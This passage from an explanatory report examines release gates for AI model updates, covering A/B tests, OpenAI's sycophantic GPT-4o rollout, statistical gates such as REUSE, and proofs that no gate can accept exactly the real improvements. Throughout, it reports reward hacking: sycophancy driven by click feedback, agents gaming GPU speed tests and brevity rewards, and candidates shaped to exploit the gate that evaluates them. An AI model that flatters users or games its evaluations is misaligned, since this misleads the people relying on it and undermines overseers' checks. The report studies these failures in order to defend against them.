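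These results don't transfer directly to a gate against reward hacking. The canary was simulated on tabular data, every mistake counted equally, and the correct answers always arrived eventually. A chatbot's harmful answer can be far worse than having to retrain a model, and there may be no correct answer to compare it with. The canary also could help only a little on streams where most new models were improvements. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metrics they were meant to improve. A canary could prevent more mistakes in such a setting, provided its metrics can detect them.

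### Guardrail metrics

Live tests also need guardrail metrics, like those in Spotify's rule, that must not worsen beyond an agreed margin even if the main metric improves. Common choices are response time, error rate and the share of unsafe outputs.

Suppose a new support assistant raises satisfaction ratings by 3 points, but the share of customers who ask about the same problem again rises from 10% to 12%. The assistant may sound more helpful without solving more problems. A gate that uses repeat contacts as a guardrail would block it if the live test is large enough to detect the increase.

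Detecting that rise with 95% confidence and 80% power takes about 3,800 conversations per version, or about four days if each version handles 1,000 a day. Detecting a rise in unsafe replies from 1 to 2 per 1,000 takes about 23,500 conversations per version, or more than three weeks at the same rate. A canary that lasts one afternoon can therefore catch crashes and large failures, but a clean result is only weak evidence that rarer harms are absent.

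Teams can also set an upper limit on the main metric. Kohavi, Tang and Xu, in a later textbook also called *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describe an alert that went off a few hours into a test at Bing because revenue was too high. Such alerts usually indicate a serious bug, such as billing advertisers twice or showing a page with only adverts on it. This time the gain was real, and came from a new title layout that raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significantly harming the main measures of user experience. An implausibly large gain is therefore a good reason to pause a rollout and look at the outputs, but an automatic block would have rejected this improvement.

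### Worse search results and higher revenue

In another Bing experiment, a bug gave users very poor search results. Kohavi and colleagues report that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives judged progress by its share of all searches and by revenue, so a gate that used these measures would have promoted the bug.

People who didn't find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more adverts because the adverts were now more relevant than the results around them. To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

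queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. An experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't show which version is better. Queries per session are hard to interpret because they may rise when people are struggling and fall when people have given up. Sessions per user are more informative because satisfied users come back more often. Bing made sessions per user a key component of its main criterion.

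In an invented example, the average user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, or 20 queries in total. A worse version of the search engine reduces sessions to 9 but raises queries per session to 2.5. Total queries rise to 22.5, a gain of 12.5%, even though visits fall by 10%.

Nobody had trained Bing to give poor results, so this was a bug, not reward hacking. But a system trained to increase queries or revenue could have learned the same behaviour, and an experiment that measured only those numbers would have shown an improvement.

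Longer tests can reverse such a result. Linden (2012) recalls that pop-up adverts at Amazon won their A/B tests because they raised revenue in the very short term. They stayed up for months until the company could show that they were hurting both customers' happiness and revenue in the long term. A team can collect this long-term evidence by keeping a small random group of users on the incumbent after the release.

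Running an experiment longer does not always make its estimates more precise. For several of Bing's key metrics, the confidence interval for the percentage change did not narrow over time. Early trends can also mislead. In one experiment, the cumulative effect climbed for four days and seemed about to turn positive, but Kohavi and colleagues warn that such trends often appear without any real change in how users respond.

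Sessions per user is a suitable measure of success for a search engine but may be a poor one for a chatbot. People return to a good search engine because it answers their questions, but they may return to a chatbot because they have become emotionally dependent on it, which would also raise sessions per user.

### The signals behind the GPT-4o release

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, described earlier, passed a live test with a similar weakness. Before a release, OpenAI ran offline tests of skills such as maths, coding and chat, and experienced staff talked to the model in what they called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused mostly on harm by malicious users. OpenAI then ran a small A/B test that collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

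The clicks were the hackable signal because the same kind of feedback was used in both training and evaluating the candidate. If users tend to approve of replies that agree with them, a more agreeable model earns more reward in training and better ratings in the live test. The test could show that users liked the model, but not whether it was useful.

The new reward and the update's other changes, including those involving memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, an effect that testing each change separately could not reveal.

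OpenAI's release process had no direct measure of sycophancy. The company had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made them part of the process. It also had not explicitly asked its expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The testers who felt that something was slightly off could therefore give only a vague warning, while the metrics looked good.

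OpenAI rolled the update out to ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in only two days, which left little time to notice slower effects. People at the company decided to roll it back, and the rollback began three days after the rollout finished. An automatic trigger based on thumbs-up clicks might not have fired, since users in the A/B test had seemed to like the model.

### What OpenAI changed

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the failure, OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. In a fuller account published on 2 May, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches based on proxy measurements or expert judgement, even when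 A/B tests look good.

Under this policy, the testers' unease could have stopped the April update. The policy also makes the gate less automatic and will probably cause more false blocks, because a tester's sense that something is off can be wrong. OpenAI also said it might add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model before launch and comment on it directly. Written comments could reveal problems that clicks can't, although volunteers may not be typical users.

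OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports the sycophancy measurements that had been missing. On stored conversations chosen because they might provoke sycophancy, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of the standard model's replies. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less among paying users. These figures are based on the replies, so they don't depend on whether users enjoyed being flattered.

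The test results may still be too favourable, because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If the same grader produced both that reward and the test results, the results are not a held-out measure.

It is less clear whether a poor sycophancy score alone can now block a public release. The GPT-5 card's sycophancy section gives no score that a model must reach. OpenAI later published an addendum with new tests for emotional reliance, comparing ChatGPT's default model from August with the version launched in October 2025, the month the addendum came out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that can block a model, but these apply before OpenAI's own staff may use it widely as a coding agent.

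## Using the same gate many times

A company that updates its support assistant every week puts about 50 candidates a year through the same gate. Suppose the gate tests each one at the 5% level and none is better than the incumbent. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false promotion during the year is about 92%. Some AI agents now propose changes to their own prompts or code, and a single run of such an agent can test more than a thousand candidates.

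### Three ways for errors to build up

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, separate three causes of false promotions in long runs.

One repeated use of a gate is picking the best of several candidates. Suppose a gate compares each of eight candidates with the incumbent on 2,000 tasks, and each candidate's pass/fail result differs from the incumbent's on 10% of them. If all eight are as good as the incumbent, each measured lead still has a standard error of 0.7 points. With independent errors, the best of the eight will seem to lead by about 1 point on average. A rule that promotes the top scorer whenever it is ahead would promote a candidate more than 99% of the time.

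The second cause is repeated testing, as in the weekly updates. Both causes would apply even if the team collected new test data for every round, and a standard correction for the number of tests can handle both.

The third cause arises only when a team reuses its test set. Ordinary statistical tests assume that nobody used the test data to design the candidate. If the designer has seen earlier scores on the same data, later candidates can fit chance patterns in that data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this effect using data with random labels, on which no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst looked through 10,000 attributes and kept 500 whose correlation with the labels had the same sign in the training data and in a held-out set of 10,000 examples. The analyst combined these into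 one classifier, which scored over 63% on the held-out set.

The analyst had used the held-out set only to check attributes one at a time. Each attribute that passed had a chance correlation of about 0.015 with the held-out labels, which is too small to matter alone. Combining 500 of them multiplies the effect by √500, to about 0.34 standard deviations, enough to get 63% of the labels right.

### Selection is also optimisation

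Choosing among finished candidates by the gate's score optimizes for that score, even if nobody trained on it. This optimization can be measured as the KL divergence between choosing by score and choosing at random, rather than between two models' outputs. By the best-of-n formula, keeping the highest-scoring of 20 candidates gives a divergence of at most log 20 − 19/20, or about 2.05 nats. Five such rounds can add up to 10.2 nats, slightly more than a single choice from 60,000 candidates.

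A systematic flaw in the score is more dangerous than random errors, which only make the winner look better than it is. Suppose 5% of candidates have learned a trick that gives them a higher score than any candidate without it. The top scorer among 20 candidates will have the trick 64% of the time. Selection makes the trick almost 13 times as common among promoted candidates as among all candidates, although no training run used the gate's score as a reward.

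### Limiting what the test set gives away

Dwork and colleagues proposed letting analysts query a held-out set only through a program that reveals very little about it. Their Thresholdout algorithm compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the held-out score is close to it. If they differ, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the random-label experiment.

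A second algorithm, SparseValidate, answers only yes or no and limits both the number of questions and the number of yes answers. If an analyst sees only these answers, at most m questions and B yes answers allow at most about mᴮ possible histories, so the risk of error grows by at most that factor.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applies a similar idea to machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit many models and adjust them to the public scores. Its leaderboard releases a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With k submissions and n test cases, the worst-case error grows roughly as (log k / n)^(1/3), whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it grows with √k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 therefore multiplies the error by about 1.3 on the Ladder and by 10 on an ordinary leaderboard.

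### How REUSE divides its error budget

Sun and colleagues' gate, REUSE, builds on the idea of counting histories. The team chooses an error level α, such as 5%. With probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the whole run is then a real improvement in the average score on the kind of task the test set represents. The procedure works as follows:

1. Before the run, the team draws a test set that played no part in development. The gate uses this set in every round.
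2. In each round, a proposer, such as a language model, creates K candidates. It can use separate development data and the gate's past decisions.
3. The gate runs the incumbent and all the candidates on the same test tasks. For each candidate, it counts the tasks on which exactly one of the two systems passes, and how many of those the candidate wins.
4. A sign test calculates how often a fair coin would produce at least that many wins. The candidate passes if this probability is below the limit for the round.
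5. If several candidates pass, the gate promotes the one with the largest measured gain. It tells the proposer only which candidate it promoted, if any, and keeps all the scores secret.

The secrecy in the last step makes the guarantee possible. In one round with eight candidates, the gate can promote one of the eight or reject them all, so there are only nine possible decisions. Once the proposer's random choices are fixed, the decision alone determines the next set of candidates. The gate can therefore treat every candidate that might ever appear as part of one list that existed before the run, and correct for the length of that list.

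Before round t, after p promotions, there are C(t − 1, p) ways to choose the rounds in which the promotions happened and Kᵖ ways to choose the winners. Each of these histories leads to K new candidates. REUSE gives each comparison an error budget of

δ = α / [t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · Kᵖ⁺¹]

The factors t(t + 1) and (p + 1)(p + 2) divide α among the rounds and promotion counts so that the total never exceeds α, however long the run lasts. Half of δ goes to the sign test and half to a lower bound on the size of the gain.

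If the candidate and the incumbent disagree on a share d of the n tasks, the smallest true gain that the gate can reliably detect is about

Δ = √[2d · log(2/δ) / n]

Suppose there are 2,000 tasks, 8 candidates a round, 10% disagreement and an α of 0.05. In round 1, the budget for each comparison, δ, is 0.05 / (2 × 2 × 8), or about 0.0016, and the smallest detectable gain is 2.7 points. By round 100, after three promotions, there are about 80 million possible histories (156,849 × 512), δ is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the smallest detectable gain is 6.0 points.

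| Test tasks | Round | Promotions so far | Possible histories | Smallest detectable gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 3 | 80 million | 6.0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3 | 80 million | 2.7 |

Three promotions raise the bar by 2.0 points, while 99 rounds without a promotion raise it by only 1.3. A team that uses REUSE should therefore avoid using promotions on tiny gains.

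The formula is an approximation for large tests. With 200 disagreements, a candidate has to win 123 of them in round 1, a measured lead of 2.3 points, and 157 in round 100, a lead of 5.7 points. A single ordinary test at the 5% level would require 113 wins, a lead of 1.3 points. Sun and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of threshold rules, a determined proposer can force a false promotion if the standard rises much more slowly than this.

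### The rules compared over 200 rounds

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that predicts which type of tree covers a piece of land. In each of 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter language model proposed up to eight changes to the program's settings. They repeated the run with 30 random seeds and counted a promotion as false if it brought no gain on 50,000 separate examples.

The table compares four rules. Best-of-8 promotes the top scorer whenever it is ahead. The PACE-style rule tests each candidate at the 5% level. The Bonferroni-style rule divides the 5% by the 1,600 possible tests in a run.

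| Rule | Test tasks | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 2,000 | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| PACE-style | 2,000 | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Bonferroni-style | 2,000 | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 2,000 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |
| Best-of-8 | 10,000 | 14.2 | 71 | 7.19 |
| PACE-style | 10,000 | 8.1 | 3 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni-style | 10,000 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.90 |
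| REUSE | 10,000 | 5.9 | 0 | 7.19 |

With 2,000 tasks, 19% of best-of-8's promotions were false. They did little lasting damage, since the worst lowered the score by 0.89 points and the final gain matched REUSE's. Some may have been tiny real gains, because even with 50,000 examples the standard error is about 0.14 points at 10% disagreement. The main drawback was replacing a working system 75 times for no measurable benefit, which can be expensive in production, where each replacement requires a shadow run and a canary.

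REUSE's high final gain comes from both its statistical test and the way its proposer screened candidates. The proposer first improved its drafts on the development data and submitted only those that did clearly better there. In a follow-up with ten new seeds, it used the test set only about four times per run. The average gain per promotion was about 2.2 points, compared with 0.5 under best-of-8. When a gate tests one preselected candidate at a time, K is 1, and on the fourth test, after two promotions, the smallest detectable gain is only about 3.2 points.

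In 30 runs with 2,000 tasks, a variant of REUSE that tested a candidate in every round made 30 promotions, while the Bonferroni-style rule made 38. A team could probably improve the Bonferroni-style rule too by drafting changes on development data first.

The Bonferroni-style rule also made no false promotions, although its proposer saw every test score and the rule does not correct for candidates shaped by earlier results. The experiment therefore doesn't show that this third cause produces errors a simple correction would miss. REUSE's advantage here is its proof, which also covers proposers that exploit the test set far more aggressively than the one in the experiment did.

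REUSE can also give a lower bound on the total gain since the start of the run. With 2,000 tasks, its best lower bound averaged 3.1 points, less than half of the 7.0 points measured on the separate examples.

### Testing by betting

The PACE-style rule simplifies a gate that *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) introduced for agents that rewrite their own prompts. The original gate treats each comparison as a series of bets. A candidate starts with a stake of 1. Each time it disagrees with the incumbent, the stake grows by 50% if the candidate is right and shrinks by 50% if it is wrong. The gate promotes the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row or a longer run of mostly wins.

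A candidate that is no better than the incumbent has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the gate checks. The gate can therefore stop testing as soon as a candidate reaches 20, which saves test runs.

ZayxShawn compared the betting gate with the common rule of keeping any change that raises the score, using small language models that answered school maths questions. The test set had only 40 questions, and the models' answers varied between attempts. When there was no large improvement to find, the common rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, while the betting gate accepted fewer than one. On a separate test of 120 questions, 72% to 100% of the changes the common rule accepted showed no gain, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points.

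The betting gate misses small gains. With these bets, the stake tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements. If the two systems disagree on 10% of tasks, a candidate that is truly 2 points better wins only 60% of those disagreements, so the gate would reject it more often than not, no matter how large the test is. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the gate is a poor choice when missing a small improvement is worse than accepting a useless change.

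Its guarantee also covers each candidate separately, not the whole run, so 100 useless candidates could still lead to five false promotions. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, each run included 1,600 tests at the 5% level, which would have produced about 80 false passes if every candidate had been exactly as good as the incumbent. The PACE-style rule made only four false promotions in 30 runs, presumably because most candidates were clearly worse than the incumbent.

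### Paying for fresh data instead

Using new test tasks every round would remove the third cause, but 50 rounds of 2,000 tasks would require 100,000 tasks. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which the team refreshes its reference data after each promotion. The paper's Two-Gate rule separates tasks where the incumbent fails from tasks where it succeeds. The candidate's gains on the first group must exceed the largest change the rule allows on the second, plus the estimation errors.

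This rule stops working as a system gets close to a perfect score. Suppose the incumbent passes 97% of tasks, the rule allows an average change of 2 points on those tasks, and the estimation errors add up to another 2 points. The rule can then validate improvements only for systems that score below about 96.1%, so it would block every candidate. Cai and colleagues show that measuring each candidate's actual losses, rather than assuming the largest allowed change, raises this limit. Even so, as gains shrink, confirming them can take more evaluation.

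### Why reuse often does less harm than theory allows

The theory covers the worst case, and real developers rarely try to learn the test set's quirks. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to submissions from a Kaggle competition, they found little overfitting even with the ordinary leaderboard. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarises two larger studies. In one, researchers built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy dropped, but models that had done better on the old tests mostly did better on the new ones too. In the other, researchers examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

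Bertran and colleagues then had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, including image recognition, language modelling and reward modelling. The agents tried up to several hundred versions and saw a validation score for each. Scores on hidden data closely followed the validation scores on every task.

They suggest that successful strategies are simple. In their tests, another model summarised each strategy in at most 32 tokens, and a fresh agent with no access to the validation data tried to reproduce the result from the summary. The agent came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A strategy that fits into 32 tokens can't contain much information about the quirks of a particular test set.

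The agents also did at least as well when they learned only whether each new model had beaten the previous best. This supports returning only decisions, as REUSE does, since keeping the scores secret may hinder developers very little.

Overfitting did appear when the researchers gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the hidden one. A fresh agent given a summary of at most 128 tokens could not reproduce any of these 38 results, and it also failed on 6 of the other 64. A gate could run the same check on a suspicious gain, but it would catch only gains that depend on particular test examples. A fresh agent could still reproduce a trick that inflates the score on any example, such as adding headings to get a higher score from an AI judge.

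### Agents that hacked less after selection

Repeatedly selecting for a higher score does not always increase reward hacking. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a system that rewrote a research agent's code 99 times over eight days. The system kept a rewrite only if the new agent earned a higher average grade on a set of research tasks, and it kept seven.

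The team then tested for hacking on a different kind of task, writing fast code for graphics processors. An agent saw how fast its code ran in isolation, and the team measured how much of the speedup remained when the code ran in a real training program. The original agent hacked in 55% of 38 test cases, an intermediate version in 39% and the final version in 32%. A version that human engineers had developed over two years hacked in 39%.

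The drop from 55% to 32% is a difference of about nine cases, all from one line of agents, and Srikanth and colleagues do not know which rewrites caused it. One possible reason is that the final agent's prompts remind it that hidden data will determine its score. Another is that agents saw only a public score while working on a task, but the system graded them on private data, so tricks that raised only the public score did not help them survive.

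The finding therefore supports selecting on held-out results, but it doesn't show that selecting on an arbitrary metric is safe. Srikanth and colleagues also warn that noise can lead the system to accept a bad rewrite, which every later rewrite builds on.

### A valid guarantee for a poor score

Like the lower bounds on logged rewards, all these guarantees concern only the score that the gate measures. Sun and colleagues define an improvement as a higher average score on the task distribution, so any promotion that achieves one counts as correct. ZayxShawn likewise notes that a gate can't certify improvements that its test set doesn't cover.

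In Wahi's production case, a new prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate by about 57 points without making the system more precise. If REUSE had used the judge's verdicts as its score, it would have promoted this prompt, since a lead that large would exceed the threshold in any of the rounds worked out above. The guarantee would still have held, because the new prompt does pass the judge more often.

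## What a gate cannot guarantee

Even with a guarantee like REUSE's, whether a higher score means a better system depends on how the score relates to the intended objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows how close that relation has to be.

### When a proxy can be hacked

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Let J₁(π) be the average true reward that policy π earns and J₂(π) its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

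J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, the two rewards put some pair of policies in opposite orders. A tie on either reward does not count.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate hackable and unhackable proxies with a cleaning robot. Its owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each, but the proxy reward gives points only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, this proxy is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer those two clean.

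The first proxy also becomes hackable once the robot is allowed to act randomly. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. If the robot instead cleans only the attic half the time and nothing otherwise, it averages 0.5 on both, so the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the general case. Over all stochastic policies, a proxy can be hacked unless it ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is constant. Average reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, so each reward has a direction in which it rises fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change to the policy raises one reward and lowers the other. Considering only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent hacking, because small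 changes in every direction are still possible.

Language models sample their words from a probability distribution, so almost any reward used to train one is hackable in this sense, but training will not necessarily lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it also counts reversals that training would never reach. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before deployment, as a promotion gate does.

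A gate compares only a few policies. For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues showed that some unhackable proxy always exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, but a team can't tell from this whether its own proxy is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) also found that the theorem needs an extra condition, which fails whenever the set contains just two policies. The theorem therefore doesn't apply when a gate compares one candidate with one incumbent, and the proxy may rank them correctly, rank them wrongly or tie them.

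A release gate also doesn't need an unhackable proxy, because it can misrank some pairs of candidates as long as it doesn't promote one that is worse than the incumbent. *Correlated Proxies* gives a definition of hackability that is closer to this requirement, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it. Under that definition, a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than a reference policy.

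Even a perfect reward can mislead if the test environment is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* bounds the damage for agents tested in a simulator. If each step earns between 0 and 1, and the simulator's next-step predictions are off by at most δ, the largest reversal is at most about H²δ, where H is roughly the number of steps that matter. Small simulator errors therefore matter more on longer tasks. With δ = 0.001, the bound is 0.1 out of a possible 10 points for a 10-step task and 10 out of 100 for a 100-step task.

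### A second metric that is also a proxy

Suppose a gate requires a gain on two metrics. If the intended objective is a weighted sum of the two, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight, every promotion is correct. If it is not, and candidates can vary freely, some candidate gains on both metrics and loses on the objective. (The only exceptions are pairs of metrics that no candidate could raise together.)

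For example, a company wants its support assistant to solve problems, state facts accurately and be courteous, and its objective weights the three equally. Its reward is the sum of the scores for problems solved and courtesy. Its second metric is an AI judge's rating, which is the same sum with courtesy counted twice. A candidate gains 3 points on courtesy, loses 1 on problems solved and loses 3 on accuracy. The reward rises by 2 and the judge's rating by 5, but the objective falls by 1. Replacing the judge with an accuracy check would block this candidate and, in this simple case, every other candidate that lowers the objective.

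Keeta's averaged score lets a gain on one measure offset a loss on the other. Training on a combined reward has the same weakness, even when both parts are sound. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct answers and for short ones. A model can always get the reward for brevity, but it gets the reward for correctness only some of the time. One model learned to give a wrong, eight-token answer to a maths question. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the sum of the two rewards had a pass@4 (the chance of a correct answer within four attempts) of 0.220, compared with 0.581 when brevity was rewarded only in correct answers.

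Wang and Huang argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) that evaluation always leaves some quality unmeasured and that an optimised system will neglect it. In their model, a system divides limited effort among several qualities. Suppose two qualities are equally important, each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and only the first is measured. If the evaluation and the true objective have equal influence on the system, it puts 80% of its effort into the measured quality instead of the ideal 50%. Total quality is then about 5% below the best possible.

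That loss is relative to an ideal system, so the candidate may still be much better than the incumbent. The argument is more worrying for agents, because Wang and Huang assume that each pair of interacting tools adds something new to check. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so a fixed set of metrics could cover a smaller share of what needs checking as tools are added.

### Why no gate can accept exactly the improvements

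Better metrics would not produce a perfect gate for every possible program. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, treat candidates as programs and the gate as another program that must always finish with a verdict. They prove that no such gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else:

1. Give a program a true score of 1 if it finishes and outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. The incumbent outputs 0, so a candidate is an improvement only if it outputs 1.
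2. Suppose a gate exists that always finishes and accepts exactly the improvements.
3. Write a candidate that runs this gate on itself. If the verdict is "accept", the candidate outputs 0. If the verdict is "reject", it outputs 1.
4. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate scores 0, and the gate has made a false promotion. If the gate rejects it, the candidate scores 1, and the gate has made a false block. The gate is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

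Step 3 requires a program that can refer to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. The proof uses a simple score for convenience, but it works for any score that depends on what a program does rather than how its code is written, provided that some programs score higher than others.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no program can decide every such question about other programs. They also prove that no gate can do the easier task of finding one improvement in a list of candidates whenever the list contains one. Their counterexample is a list made up of copies of the incumbent and one candidate that outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise. They checked both proofs in Lean, a proof checker.

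Letting the gate use randomness does not help. Suppose a gate flips coins and gives the wrong verdict at most a third of the time on any candidate. Since it always finishes, it can flip only finitely many coins, so an ordinary program can try every sequence of flips and calculate the probability that the gate accepts the candidate. If the program accepted whenever that probability was at least one half, it would always be right, which the first proof shows is impossible.

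Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to write, but the gate would still fail on it. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not purely a program.

A gate can easily avoid false promotions by rejecting every candidate, or false blocks by accepting every candidate. A more useful gate accepts a candidate only with a checkable proof that the candidate is better. This gate makes no false promotions if its proof system is sound, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many real improvements.

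The theorem has little practical effect on today's gates. Nobody expects them to be right about every possible program, and the false promotions reported earlier have ordinary causes such as small test sets and flawed judges. The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but it sets no minimum error rate for the candidates a company actually builds.

### What a time limit restores

Moser and colleagues recover a guarantee by limiting the task. The gate runs each program for at most T steps and considers at most B candidates. A program's bounded score is 1 if it outputs 1 within T steps. The gate can try every candidate and return the first whose bounded score beats the incumbent's. If generating the candidates also finishes within a set time, the gate always finishes, returns only a candidate that improves this score, and finds an improvement if the list contains one.

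The self-referring candidate is no longer a problem. It would have to run the whole gate within T steps, but the gate takes longer than that because it runs each program it tests for up to T steps. The candidate therefore runs out of time and scores 0.

The same approach works for conversations if there are finitely many possible messages and turns, the probabilities of users' replies are known exactly, and each of the agent's replies has a time limit. Even then, the computation needed for an exhaustive check grows quickly. With 10 possible user messages at each of 6 turns, there are a million conversations. Real users can write far more than 10 different messages, so a team has to sample conversations, which gives only a statistical guarantee.

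### Approved updates that make a system worse

A guarantee about the bounded score does not protect the true score. Suppose a company tests a coding assistant on 100 tasks with a one-minute limit per task, although its customers would wait ten minutes. Each update makes the assistant hurry on 16 tasks that it used to solve slowly. It now solves 8 of them within a minute, which raises the bounded score, but gets the other 8 wrong, which lowers the true score.

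| Version | Solved within a minute (gate's score) | Solved more slowly | Not solved | Solved in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 90 |
| 1 | 48 | 34 | 18 | 82 |
| 2 | 56 | 18 | 26 | 74 |
| 3 | 64 | 2 | 34 | 66 |

The gate correctly measures an 8-point gain in its own score with each update, but the company ends up with an assistant that solves 24 fewer tasks. Comparing version 3 with version 0 under the same time limit would make the updates look even better. Moser and colleagues proved that chains like this exist for any even number of tasks, without self-reference or anyone trying to fool the gate.

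The damage in this example is limited. Every task solved within a minute is really solved, so the true score can't fall below the gate's score. The company can therefore lose at most the 50 slow successes it started with, minus any gain in the gate's score. If the metric also counts false successes, as when a judge accepts wrong answers, the true score can fall below the gate's score.

Moser and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation occasionally with a larger time budget. A ten-minute test would expose the loss here, especially if the company compared the new version with the last one that had passed the long test. They do not say how quickly the true score could fall if the process that proposes updates adapts to the schedule of long tests.

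### How candidates come to depend on the gate

The impossibility proof uses a candidate model that runs the release gate and then does the opposite of what the verdict calls for. This may seem contrived, since no company would submit such a model, but Moser and colleagues argue that candidates can come to depend on a gate in more ordinary ways. An agent that proposes updates might ask the reviewer for an opinion, learn from past acceptances and rejections, or read the reviewer's comments. Training and selection then favour whatever the gate accepts, even if nobody intends this. OpenAI's GPT-4o update is a mild example, because OpenAI used data on users' clicks both in training the model and in deciding to approve it.

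The reply is only partly convincing. A model that has learned what a judge scores highly does not become good whenever the judge rejects it, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly. But the reply does show that error rates measured on unrelated candidates may understate the errors on candidates shaped by the gate. The self-referring construction would fail if a team could generate candidates with no information about the gate, though Moser and colleagues consider this a strong restriction. REUSE takes a step in that direction by revealing only which candidate it promoted.

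Scrivens (2026) derives a limit on gates that classify updates as safe or unsafe from measured features, without relying on self-reference (*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*). If safe and unsafe updates overlap in those features, a stricter threshold also rejects more safe updates. Scrivens shows that if the rate of accepting unsafe updates shrinks fast enough for its total to stay bounded, the total for safe updates usually stays bounded too, though there are exceptions for rates that shrink very slowly.

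The effect depends on the number of updates and how far apart the groups are. The table assumes normally distributed features and lets the rates of accepting unsafe updates add up to 1 over the series.

| Updates | Unsafe updates accepted | Safe updates accepted, groups 1 standard deviation apart | Safe updates accepted, groups 3 standard deviations apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 15% | 83% |
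| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.8% | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.009% | 4% |

The theoretical limit matters less than better measurements to a company that makes 50 updates a year, but it could stop nearly all progress for an agent that rewrites itself thousands of times.

Scrivens proposes accepting only updates that come with a proof of safety. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, such a gate accepted 35.2% of safe updates and no unsafe ones, assuming an estimated constant in the proof was correct. *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), the companion paper, reports that all 18 classifiers tested failed. It also notes that the GPT-2 test defined safety using only ten prompts, so the result falls far short of proving that a chatbot is safe.

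### What happens when a detector becomes a reward

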